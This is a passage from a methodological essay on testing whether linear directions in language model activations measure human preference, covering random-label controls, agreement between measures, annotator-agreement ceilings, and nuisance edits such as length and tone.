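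The direction beats both baselines by more than eight points, so it must carry some information that they miss, but it could still depend heavily on length. Suppose the score gap between the preferred and rejected replies is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts with equal variance. One part is unrelated to length and has the right sign in 66% of pairs, while the other depends only on length and has the right sign in 50%. Their sum has the right sign in 61.5% of pairs, well above what length can achieve alone, yet length accounts for half of the variance in the gap. To detect this dependence, a researcher has to vary length while preference stays the same.

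Kirin's study covers one model family, Ouro, and one dataset, HH-RLHF. On a sample of 200 pairs, all three Ouro models tested had the same order problem, with accuracies of 94.5–95.0% when the preferred reply came first and 58–60% for the content part. But Ouro's looped design is unusual and HH-RLHF labels are noisy, so the corrected accuracies are weak evidence of how well a direction would predict human choices in another model or with cleaner labels.

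### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to find out how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. Kirin notes that baselines such as length are not control tasks.

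A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control task's arbitrary tags. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn arbitrary tags almost as well.

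Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language and that researchers should use the most accurate probe available. The objection is weaker for a preference direction, which has to score replies that nobody has labelled.

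The control works for words because the same words recur in the test set, whereas replies to new prompts do not. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which reply in each pair is "preferred" and keeps each pair entirely on one side of the split, any probe should get about 50%, however much it can memorise, so a higher figure suggests a leak. With Kirin's April split, this control could have produced about the 90% in the example above. One toss has to set the labels for both Δ and −Δ, because giving them independent random labels would bring accuracy back to 50% and hide the leak.

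*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler control that shuffles the training labels but not the test labels. This tests whether accuracy depends on the match between labels and activations, and not just on label proportions or the fitting procedure.

Random labels can also be used to test for a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer if inserted into a run without reasoning. The probes might have relied on a token's position in the reasoning, so one control gives each position a fixed random label and another shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position. For preference, a researcher could shuffle labels among replies of similar length, which keeps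 any link between length and preference but breaks the others. The accuracy that remains shows how much a probe can gain from length.

Researchers who compute a direction without training a classifier can randomise the direction itself. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this for directions meant to detect whether a model recognises it is being tested. The original method averages the differences between paired activations. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging, which removes the intended meaning. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Those scores used the best layer and counted an AUROC below 0.5 as favourably as one above it, so even a meaningless direction could score well by chance. Yen found that on a test with 170 items, random directions commonly scored between 0.09 and 0.91 at the last layer.

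Passing a random-label control does not show what a probe has learned from the real labels. In Noël's data, a classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993, which fell to 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. The classifier therefore passed the control without any access to the model's activations. A direction that tracked only friendliness could likewise predict human choices above chance and fall to 50% on random labels.

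## Agreement with independent measures of preference

If a direction measures how much people prefer a reply, its scores should agree with other measures of the same preference. But two measures can agree because they share an error. Suppose a second direction, fitted to the same labels in another model, also ranks the friendlier wine-stain reply first. If the annotators were biased toward friendly endings, both directions may reflect that bias, and the second ranking adds almost no evidence to the first.

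### Labels, annotators, text features and model families

A second measure is most informative when it uses different labels, different annotators and a different model family, and doesn't respond to the same irrelevant features of the text as the first. Kirin's held-out pairs don't meet this standard, because tracking any habit the annotators share counts as a success.

Text features can produce agreement even when the labels contain no information. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the pairs. Swapping half the labels removed all information about preference, but it raised the correlation between the models' scores and reply length from 0.16 to 0.39. Two such models could agree with each other because both favour long replies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reported a similar result, in which reward models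 trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences picked up on text format instead.

A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Compared with reward models built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher and words about relationships lower. The difference appeared even with identical preference data and training settings, and the researchers traced it to the underlying language models. A direction in a Llama model may therefore agree with a Llama-based reward model because both reflect Llama's biases, rather than because the direction measures human preferences.

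Using a judge from a different model family doesn't remove every shared error. If the errors of n judges all correlate at ρ, the judges provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten language model judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.21. Model family and prompt style did not adequately explain the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. Agreement among judges can't reveal shared errors because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, judges that consistently make the same mistake never contradict one another.

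The table ranks the usual candidates from least to most independent.

| Second measure | What it usually shares with the direction |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the same dataset | Labels, annotators, instructions and often the model family |
| Held-out labels from the same dataset | Annotators, instructions and the source of the replies |
| Language model judge, or a reward model trained on other data | Sensitivity to length and style, and other errors common to language models |
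| New annotators choosing between replies | The form of the question |
| New annotators rating replies one at a time | Ideally, only the preference itself |

An automated judge can be fairly independent of the direction and still measure human preference poorly, as the public reward model in *DualEval* did on coding tasks. Even if the direction agrees with a judge and the judge agrees with people, the direction may not agree with people. If both correlations are 0.6, for example, the correlation between the direction and people could be anything from −0.28 to 1.

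Replacing choices with ratings makes the test harder, and some loss of agreement is normal. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, one model's correlation with human judgments was 0.55 when it compared pairs and 0.42 when it scored items one at a time.

### Correction for attenuation

Random error in either measure lowers their correlation. The standard correction is

r_corrected = r / √(r_xx · r_yy)

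Here r is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each measure's variance that is not random error. The formula follows from treating every score as a true value plus independent error. The errors increase the variances but not the covariance, so the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by √(r_xx · r_yy).

Suppose a direction's scores have a reliability of 0.90, people's average ratings have a reliability of 0.50, and the two correlate at 0.40. The correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.40 / √(0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.60. Even a perfectly valid direction with the same reliability could correlate with these ratings at no more than √0.45 ≈ 0.67.

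Averaging more ratings raises this limit. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports an estimated reliability of 0.138 for a single rating of how safe a street looked and 0.525 for the averaged ratings, about what the formula gives for seven ratings. A model's predictions correlated at 0.262 with those averages. Correcting for the ratings' unreliability raises this to about 0.36, so noisy ratings do not explain most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

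To estimate the direction's own reliability, a researcher can refit it on different samples and correlate the scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does this for models that predict how authentic an image looks, using ten trained versions of each model.

The correction assumes that the two measures' errors are independent. If the 0.40 correlation in the example came entirely from a shared bias toward longer replies, the formula would still return 0.60. The result also depends on which reliability estimate is used. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent over time, across framings and when the order of the replies is swapped, and these checks can give different estimates. Because the lowest estimate produces the largest corrected correlation, studies should also report the uncorrected one.

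### How annotator disagreement limits accuracy

Disagreement also limits how often a direction can match people's choices. Suppose that on every pair a proportion p of annotators prefer the more popular reply. Two random annotators then agree with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)²

If a share p of annotators prefer the more popular reply, two random annotators agree with probability A = p² + (1 − p)². A direction that always ranked the more popular reply first would match a random annotator with probability p, which is higher than A unless everyone agrees or opinion is evenly split. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, uses a three-answer version of this formula to calculate that when annotators agree with each other 71.7% of the time, a predictor can match a random annotator at most 83.9% of the time.

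*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) overlooks this difference. Its linear probes predicted human choices in HH-RLHF with 57–62% accuracy. Because annotators reportedly agree with each other about 63% of the time, the paper concludes that the probes approach the ceiling of human consistency. But if the agreement rate A is 0.63, the ceiling p is 0.755, well above the probes' accuracy.

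The formula assumes the same split of opinion on every pair. If people were unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, they would still agree 63% of the time, but no direction could predict a person's choice more often than that. The true ceiling is therefore between 63% and 75.5%, and finding it requires several labels for each pair. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound. By the same reasoning, that level of agreement implies a ceiling of 71.4% to 82.7% for predicting a single expert's choice.

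The ceiling also varies with the subject matter. In the same study, agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of disagreements were between an annotator who called a tie and one who picked a winner, so a dataset that leaves out ties will have a higher ceiling. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that model scores matched human scores less closely where people disagreed. Llama-3.1-8B's scores correlated with human scores at 0.43 over all 500 items, but at 0.25 over the 60% on which people disagreed most.

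Even one person's choices are not fully predictable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same reply 68% of the time. If that figure is typical, a direction that perfectly captured a person's stable preferences would correctly predict between 68% and 80% of their choices.

### An early test with a known reward

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, avoided noisy labels by choosing the reward themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train three small language models to write positive film reviews, with a reward based on the sum of the words' ratings in VADER, a sentiment dictionary compiled from human ratings. They then trained a probe on the models' activations to estimate how rewarding each word was. The probe's training target was the distance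 between the activations for a positive or negative word and those for a neutral word in the same place, rather than the VADER rating itself.

If the models had learned the reward and the probe could recover it, the probe's estimates should have ranked words in roughly the same order as VADER. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09 for the three models, and only the highest value was statistically significant. One model's probe scored "precious" at −0.81, while VADER scores it at +2.7. Marks and colleagues also report that the probes got the sign right for 76–92% of words. This is hard to reconcile with such low correlations, because correct signs alone should produce a sizeable tau.

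Other probes in the same study were 99.8–100% accurate on models fine-tuned to be helpful or to be toxic. These probes only had to distinguish positive from negative versions of each text, both written by a language model. Such versions can differ in many obvious ways, and one principal component accounted for 97% of the variance in the probe inputs. The study therefore found nearly perfect agreement with labels the researchers had constructed, but almost no correlation with the known reward. The low correlations could reflect a poor probe or a model that had not learned the reward, and neither result measures human preference between replies.

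### Predicting a model's own choices

Gilg and colleagues obtained much stronger agreement, but with the model's own preferences rather than people's. Their 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. They estimated each task's utility from the choices of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, using a Thurstonian model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed noise. Gemma's utilities were fairly robust to leaving out one source of tasks at a time, correlating with the original utilities at 0.93 to 0.99.

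The probe was fitted on 4,000 tasks, with another 1,000 used to set the ridge penalty, and tested on new tasks using a separate run of choices. When each of 14 topics was held out in turn, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities fell only from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen.

A probe could score well here by detecting the kind of task without representing how much the model favours it. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to the same utilities using embeddings from a separate text encoder. The probes trained on the models' own activations predicted the utilities better, especially on new topics. But the training and test choices came from the same model in the same format, so these correlations are closer to reliability than to validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense.

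More telling tests change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with benign rewrites, inserted a reply that fulfilled each request, and computed the score at the end of the reply. Gemma's harmful replies normally scored 4.52 below the benign ones, but they scored 1.15 above when a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona. The corresponding gap for the text encoder shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not change sign, so content alone does not easily explain the reversal. The reversal occurred only in Gemma at the end of the reply, and the gap narrowed without reversing elsewhere.

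Finer changes to the persona also shifted the scores in both models. Gilg and colleagues edited one sentence of a ten-sentence biography in the prompt to make the persona love or hate a subject. Among 50 tasks, the task matching that subject had the largest score change in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

Steering Gemma at layer 23 produced a swing from about 1% to 99% across 150 pairs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so the endpoints are exploratory. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering moved Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98–99% of its choices unchanged, so Gemma can evidently make the same choices without it.

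The agreement is also weaker for some personas. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default ones, and the probe's predictions correlated positively with the evil persona's utilities, but only at +0.24. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist instead of prompting it, the original probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with the new utilities. An earlier abstract described the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the current paper concludes only that some preference information transfers.

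### True statements and preferred tasks

The direction fitted to task choices also separates true statements from false ones. Their mean scores differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores are normally distributed. Gilg and colleagues treat this as evidence that the direction generalises, but a critic could argue that it fails to distinguish preference from truth, which is a different attribute.

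Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, support the case for a general evaluation. They had a Qwen model support or oppose 175 value statements and took the first principal component of its activations as an axis. Projections onto this axis correlated at 0.964 with those onto an axis for whether words are positive or negative, and at 0.995 with those onto an axis for whether simple claims about alphabetical order are true. The second correlation may be partly due to the format, because both tasks ask the model to accept or reject a statement. But steering along the value-statement axis changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", and not between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

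Personas provide a better test because they cannot change whether a statement is true. When a prompt made Gemma a compulsive liar, the difference between true and false statements went from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations. A pure truth detector should not have reversed. But the text-encoder baseline also reversed on true and false statements under an instruction to lie, so this evidence is weaker than the reversal for harmful tasks.

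On balance, the results favour a general evaluation in Gemma. This counts as convergence for a measure of the model's own inclinations, but is a warning for a measure of human preference. People usually prefer true replies, so a direction that tracked only truth would agree with many of their choices, but it would not distinguish the more useful of two accurate answers about a wine stain.

### Six attributes in reward models

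*Probing Preference Representations* tests reward models with a benchmark called MRMBench. The benchmark freezes a reward model and trains a linear classifier on its final activations to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. This measures whether the activations contain information about these attributes, but not whether the reward score depends on them or whether people want them. For example, a model whose activations contain information about verbosity may score verbose responses higher, lower or no differently.

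On the easier version, with two labels per attribute, a leading 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same Llama model. Uneven classes inflate these figures. In the training data, 87% of replies are labeled "basic" for complexity and 75% are labeled "succinct" for verbosity. Several unrelated models score exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, as they would if the classifier gave every reply the more common label. RM-Gemma-2B has both of those scores, and its helpfulness accuracy is 71.7% on both the easier and harder versions, which suggests that its classifier labels every reply helpful, yet it averages 74.4% on the easier version.

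The benchmark has better support as a predictor of training outcomes. The researchers trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a language model. For every attribute, the reward models' accuracy on the harder version of the benchmark correlated above 0.8 with the language models' win rates. GPT-4 judged most of these comparisons, but human judgments on 200 prompts showed the same pattern for coherence, complexity and verbosity. However, the reward models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, and more data could improve both accuracy and win rate without one explaining the other.

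### Other datasets and other people

A valid measure of human preference should stay accurate across datasets. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe, trained on 500 pairs with a small Qwen model, reached 57.7% accuracy on HH-RLHF, 62.1% on UltraFeedback and 75.3% on Nectar. Only HH-RLHF contains human choices. AI produced UltraFeedback's ratings, and GPT-4 produced Nectar's rankings. When a larger Qwen model judged the replies directly, it matched 89.9% of Nectar's labels and 47.2% of HH-RLHF's. The higher accuracy on Nectar probably reflects how well one AI model can predict another's judgments.

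Galatolo and Beloucif also fitted a new probe for each dataset, so we can't tell from their results whether a single direction transfers. A stricter test would be to freeze the direction before scoring new data. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they tested a score fitted to AI ratings against teachers' choices.

Preferences also differ between people. The PRISM preference dataset records the backgrounds of its annotators, who come from many countries. When Galatolo and Beloucif grouped the data by location and age, probes on pretrained models did about as well as on standard datasets. In versions trained to be assistants, the average activations for chosen and rejected replies moved closer together or merged. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that such models are poor judges for groups with other preferences. That may be right, but the distance between averages is only indirect evidence.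 Measuring the accuracy of one frozen direction in each group would be a better test.

There is even less evidence for individuals. In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) built a steering direction for each PRISM user by combining four directions for toxicity and related attributes. Steering raised the probability of the user's preferred reply more than that of the other reply in 59.9% of 197 cases with one way of weighting the four directions and in 55.3% with another. The second figure is within sampling error of chance. It may also be too high, because Diaconescu fitted the second set of weights to the complete history of PRISM choices, which probably included the choices used in the test.

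## Testing whether the score responds to something else

Even perfect agreement between a direction's scores and people's choices doesn't show what the scores respond to. In Klein's example, T is 1 for a preferred reply and N is 1 for a reply with a friendly closing line. The scores T and T + 0.5N both have an AUROC of 1, but only T + 0.5N responds to the closing line.

The same is true for any weight on N between 0 and 1, and a larger weight can be almost as hard to notice. Suppose 90% of preferred replies have the friendly line and only 10% of the others do. T + 1.5N then has an AUROC of 0.99, even though adding the line raises the score by 1.5 and being preferred raises it by only 1.

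### Five measures

Klein uses three measures that require only target and nuisance labels. Decodability is the AUROC for the target on test data where the target and nuisance are as strongly correlated as in the training data. Leakage is how far the AUROC for the nuisance is from 0.5 among texts with the same target label, averaged over the two labels. Conflict accuracy is the AUROC for the target on texts where the target and nuisance disagree, such as preferred replies without the friendly line and other replies with it.

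The other two measures need edited texts:

nuisance shift = mean change in score when only N changes / mean score gap between the target classes

target shift = mean change in score when only T changes / mean score gap between the target classes

The gap comes from data in which T and N are uncorrelated, so the nuisance cannot inflate it. A nuisance shift of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class does. The shift is positive if the score moves towards the class that the nuisance was correlated with in training.

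Here are the values for three scores when T and N agree in 90% of texts:

| Measure | T | T + 0.5N | T + 1.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conflict accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nuisance shift | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Target shift | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the nuisance shift gives the score's weight on the nuisance, N. Leakage and conflict accuracy vary more gradually when scores contain noise. Conflict accuracy is also weak because the score −N, which contains only the nuisance, gets every conflict case right.

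### Four nuisances in two models

The targets in Klein's experiment were sentiment and occupation, not human preference. Each had a nuisance that could plausibly affect the score.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Nuisance edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 41% of 210 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation ("not", "never") | 58% of 1,427 |
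| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First-person wording | 68% of 1,083 |

Klein averaged the activations over each text's tokens at seven layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At each layer, Klein fitted a difference of class means, logistic regressions with five penalties, and four versions of partial least squares, which builds a direction from a few components that vary with the label. This gave 70 standard probes per setting. Klein fitted another 35 logistic probes after removing the nuisance from the activations. The target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts, and Klein fitted every probe on three samples of 2,000 texts.

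Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset. For the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. For the Amazon reviews, it added or removed the nuisance by paraphrasing, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language model judges then compared the original and edited texts without knowing which was which. Klein kept an edit only if both judges agreed that it left the target unchanged, did not harm fluency and made no other major change in meaning.

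According to human labels for the restaurant reviews, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits judged, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. The negation edits are less trustworthy. Two other language models flagged 12–22% of the accepted ones for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for breaking the text.

Any edit may shift a score slightly, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and changed neither the target nor the nuisance. The median absolute shift from these edits was only 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap.

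### Equal accuracy with unequal sensitivity

When the target (sentiment about service) and the nuisance (sentiment about food) agreed in 90% of training texts, the best standard probe for restaurant service in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966. Nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best, with a margin of 0.01. Edits that changed only the sentiment about food moved these probes' service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between the two service classes, so a text that criticized only the food could score much like one that criticized the service.

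The table gives the range of nuisance shifts among the equally accurate probes in each setting.

| Target and nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Service and food sentiment | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

For occupation in Qwen, 65 of the 70 standard probes were equivalent to the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998. A researcher could not choose among these probes by accuracy, yet their sensitivity to gender differed more than fourfold. When Klein read the last token, as reward models usually do, instead of averaging over the text, sensitivity varied even more among probes within 0.01 of the best, from 0.10 to 0.74.

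More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to nuisance attributes either. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between decodability and nuisance shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Probes that responded properly to the target could still respond to something else. The best service probes, with target shifts of 0.84 to 1.19, would all have passed on this kind of convergent evidence, but their food shifts ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

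### Correlated training data and overlapping directions

A simple model shows how a probe can acquire its sensitivity in two ways. Suppose that a text's activation is

h = Tu + Nv + noise

where u is the change in activation caused by the target and v is the change caused by the nuisance. Both have length 1, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. If T and N agree in a share ρ of the training texts, the difference of class means is

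w = u + kv, where k = 2ρ − 1

Changing the nuisance moves the score by w · v, and changing the target moves it by w · u. The nuisance shift is therefore

(w · v) / (w · u) = (c + k) / (1 + kc)

The shift is 0.8 when there is no overlap (c = 0) and agreement in the training data is 90%. It is 0.7 when the overlap is 0.7 and the training data has no correlation (k = 0). With both 90% agreement and an overlap of 0.7, the shift is 0.96. Balancing the training data removes the correlation but leaves the overlap.

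The Amazon reviews provide good evidence that correlation in the training data matters. When Klein gave both nuisances the same 90% agreement with sentiment in the training data, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Negation should have had the larger effect if probes relied on whatever naturally accompanies the target, because it is more common in negative reviews than in positive ones (64% against 30%), while first-person wording is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). With balanced training data, the shifts for gender, negation and first-person wording were all within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate probes.

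Food sentiment was harder to remove. With balanced data, the best service probes in Qwen still had average food shifts of 0.02 to 0.28. The median absolute shift was 0.25, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled in the average. The service and food directions overlapped, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Klein used this overlap to predict the food shift of the difference of means, with an average error of 0.11. The overlap affected logistic probes much less, because they can give more weight to parts of the activation where service and food differ.

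In simulated data, increasing the overlap raised the nuisance shift of standard probes by 0.83 to 0.87 but changed their decodability by no more than 0.03, so checking accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of the change.

### Choosing another probe or projecting out the nuisance

The simplest remedy is to choose a different probe. The usual choice is the probe with the highest decodability on development data. Klein compared this with choosing the probe with the highest conflict accuracy, which requires nuisance labels but no edits. For service in Qwen, choosing by conflict accuracy reduced the average food shift from 0.69 to 0.54 but also lowered AUROC by 0.012. It also reduced sensitivity to gender and first-person wording, usually with a smaller loss of accuracy. Choosing the probe with the least leakage was less reliable and raised the negation shift in Qwen from 0.04 to 0.07.

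A researcher can also project the nuisance out of the activation. If p is a vector of length 1 that points in the nuisance direction, the new activation is

h′ = h − (p · h)p

For a direction that has already been fitted, this is equivalent to correcting the direction itself, because

w · h′ = (w − (w · p)p) · h

In the earlier example with quality and length, projecting out length changes the difference of means from (0.78, 0.62) to (0.78, 0), which measures quality alone. When the target and nuisance directions overlap, projecting out the nuisance also removes part of the target. If their cosine is 0.7, the target shrinks to √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71 of its length, which makes it harder to distinguish from noise.

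When Klein included probes with the nuisance projected out and again chose by conflict accuracy, the food shift fell to 0.34 in Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.11 in Gemma. Gender shifts fell from more than 0.2 to 0.03 or less. AUROC fell by at most 0.007 on average. The remaining food shift shows that projection can still leave the score substantially dependent on the nuisance.

A loss of accuracy does not prove that the correction damaged the measure, because the direction for quality alone was also less accurate than the linear discriminant. In another setting, where toxicity was the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people were the nuisance, the same procedure reduced the shift in Qwen from 0.43 to 0.15 and lowered AUROC by 0.034. The judges had rejected most of the edits in this setting, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

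Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied projection to five reward models. They found a length direction by comparing the activations for concise and wordy correct answers to the same maths problems, then removed it before the reward head computed the score. Removing the direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse replies, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose among 64 answers to new maths problems, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007 and slightly raised the share of correct choices, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

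Projection did not work for every bias. Fein and colleagues could not reduce the reward models' bias towards agreeing with a user's wrong answer without losing some useful agreement or causing other problems. These tests measured reward scores and mostly correctness, so they do not show that projection brings a score closer to human preference.

Removing one nuisance can also increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the model's replies as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot in general show whether a bias was removed or replaced by another, even if the true reward is known.

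After correcting a preference direction's score, a researcher should repeat the checks on the replies that the corrected score selects. If the researcher projects out length, for example, the replies that win best-of-N sampling should not become more flattering or more confident without also becoming better. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to confirm that the reduction had worked.

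### Edits for a preference direction

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a direction fitted to human preferences. The published tests with edited replies were run on reward models. Kirin compares the probe with a rule that picks the longer reply, but notes that this comparison does not measure how much the probe relies on length.

Suppose the score is meant to measure how useful people find a reply to a household question. The table adapts Klein's edits to a reply about the wine stain.

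| Edit | Change | Desired effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Cut a sentence that repeats an earlier step | None |
| Format only | Turn numbered steps into a paragraph | None |
| Tone only | Replace a friendly closing line with a neutral one of equal length | None |
| Placebo | Replace "begin" with "start" | None |
| Target | Replace the warning about bleach with advice to use it | A clear fall |

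*DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, makes similar edits to the length, format and tone of replies. It shortens a chosen reply only when it is much longer than the rejected one, and mainly checks that enough of the original words remain. The check is stricter for mathematics and code, where a small change can make an answer wrong. Word overlap is still a weak safeguard, because deleting "not" from a warning would reverse the advice while leaving almost every word in place.

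Nobody can tell from the text alone whether an edit, such as numbering the steps in a reply, has changed people's preference. Some people may find numbered steps more useful. The researcher should therefore ask people to compare the original and edited replies, and use their answers as the standard. If people prefer the numbered version in 70% of pairs, a valid score should usually rank it higher too.

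Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this test on reward models and on language models acting as judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They made pairs of replies that differed mainly in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. For reward models, disagreement ranged from about 15% for list structure to more than 50% for jargon and vagueness, so it would have been wrong to count every formatting effect as an error.

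This measure counts which reply wins but not by how much. A score that rose by a tiny amount after every edit would look completely biased, so a study should also report the size of the shift. Klein's unit, the gap between classes, may be unsuitable for preference because the gap is small. If score differences are normally distributed, an accuracy of 61.5% implies an average gap between preferred and rejected replies of only about 0.29 standard deviations of those differences. Dividing by such a small gap would turn small errors in estimating it into large errors in the nuisance shift. The standard deviation of scores within each class would be a safer unit here, and Klein reports that it ranks the probes similarly.

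### When an edit changes more than the nuisance

Language models often correct spelling or improve the wording when asked to change only one attribute of a text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and comparing the two rewritten versions.

In one example, a reward model gave −7.6 to a film review that began with a vowel and contained many typing errors. A language model rewrote the review to begin with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowered the reward by 2 points. The language model then rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel. The errors stayed corrected and the reward remained −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero for the vowel.

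The method assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect. Length edits could easily break the first assumption if shortening removes useful examples and lengthening adds only padding. Across several reward models, Reber and colleagues estimated much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short replies gave. Placebo edits are still useful alongside this method because they show how much a score moves when no attribute of interest has changed.

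### Pairs in which people preferred the shorter reply

An easier test uses existing preference data. The researcher splits the test pairs by whether people preferred the longer or shorter reply, then reports accuracy for each group. A direction that measured only length would be 100% accurate when people preferred the longer reply and 0% accurate when they preferred the shorter one.

In Kirin's test data, picking the longer reply is right 51.8% of the time, so there are many pairs where people preferred the longer reply and many where they preferred the shorter one. An overall accuracy of 61.5% could come from about 61.5% in each group, or from 70% when people preferred the longer reply and about 52% when they preferred the shorter one. Such an uneven split would be a strong reason to suspect that the direction responds to length. High accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the shorter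 reply would not by itself rule this out, because a direction that favoured short replies would also do well on them.

The near balance suggests that the correlation between length and the preference labels did little to make Kirin's probe track length. In the simple model above, 51.8% agreement makes k only about 0.04. The probe's score could still depend on length if the directions for length and preference overlap, and the calculation doesn't cover tone or format.

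### The Construct Validity Protocol

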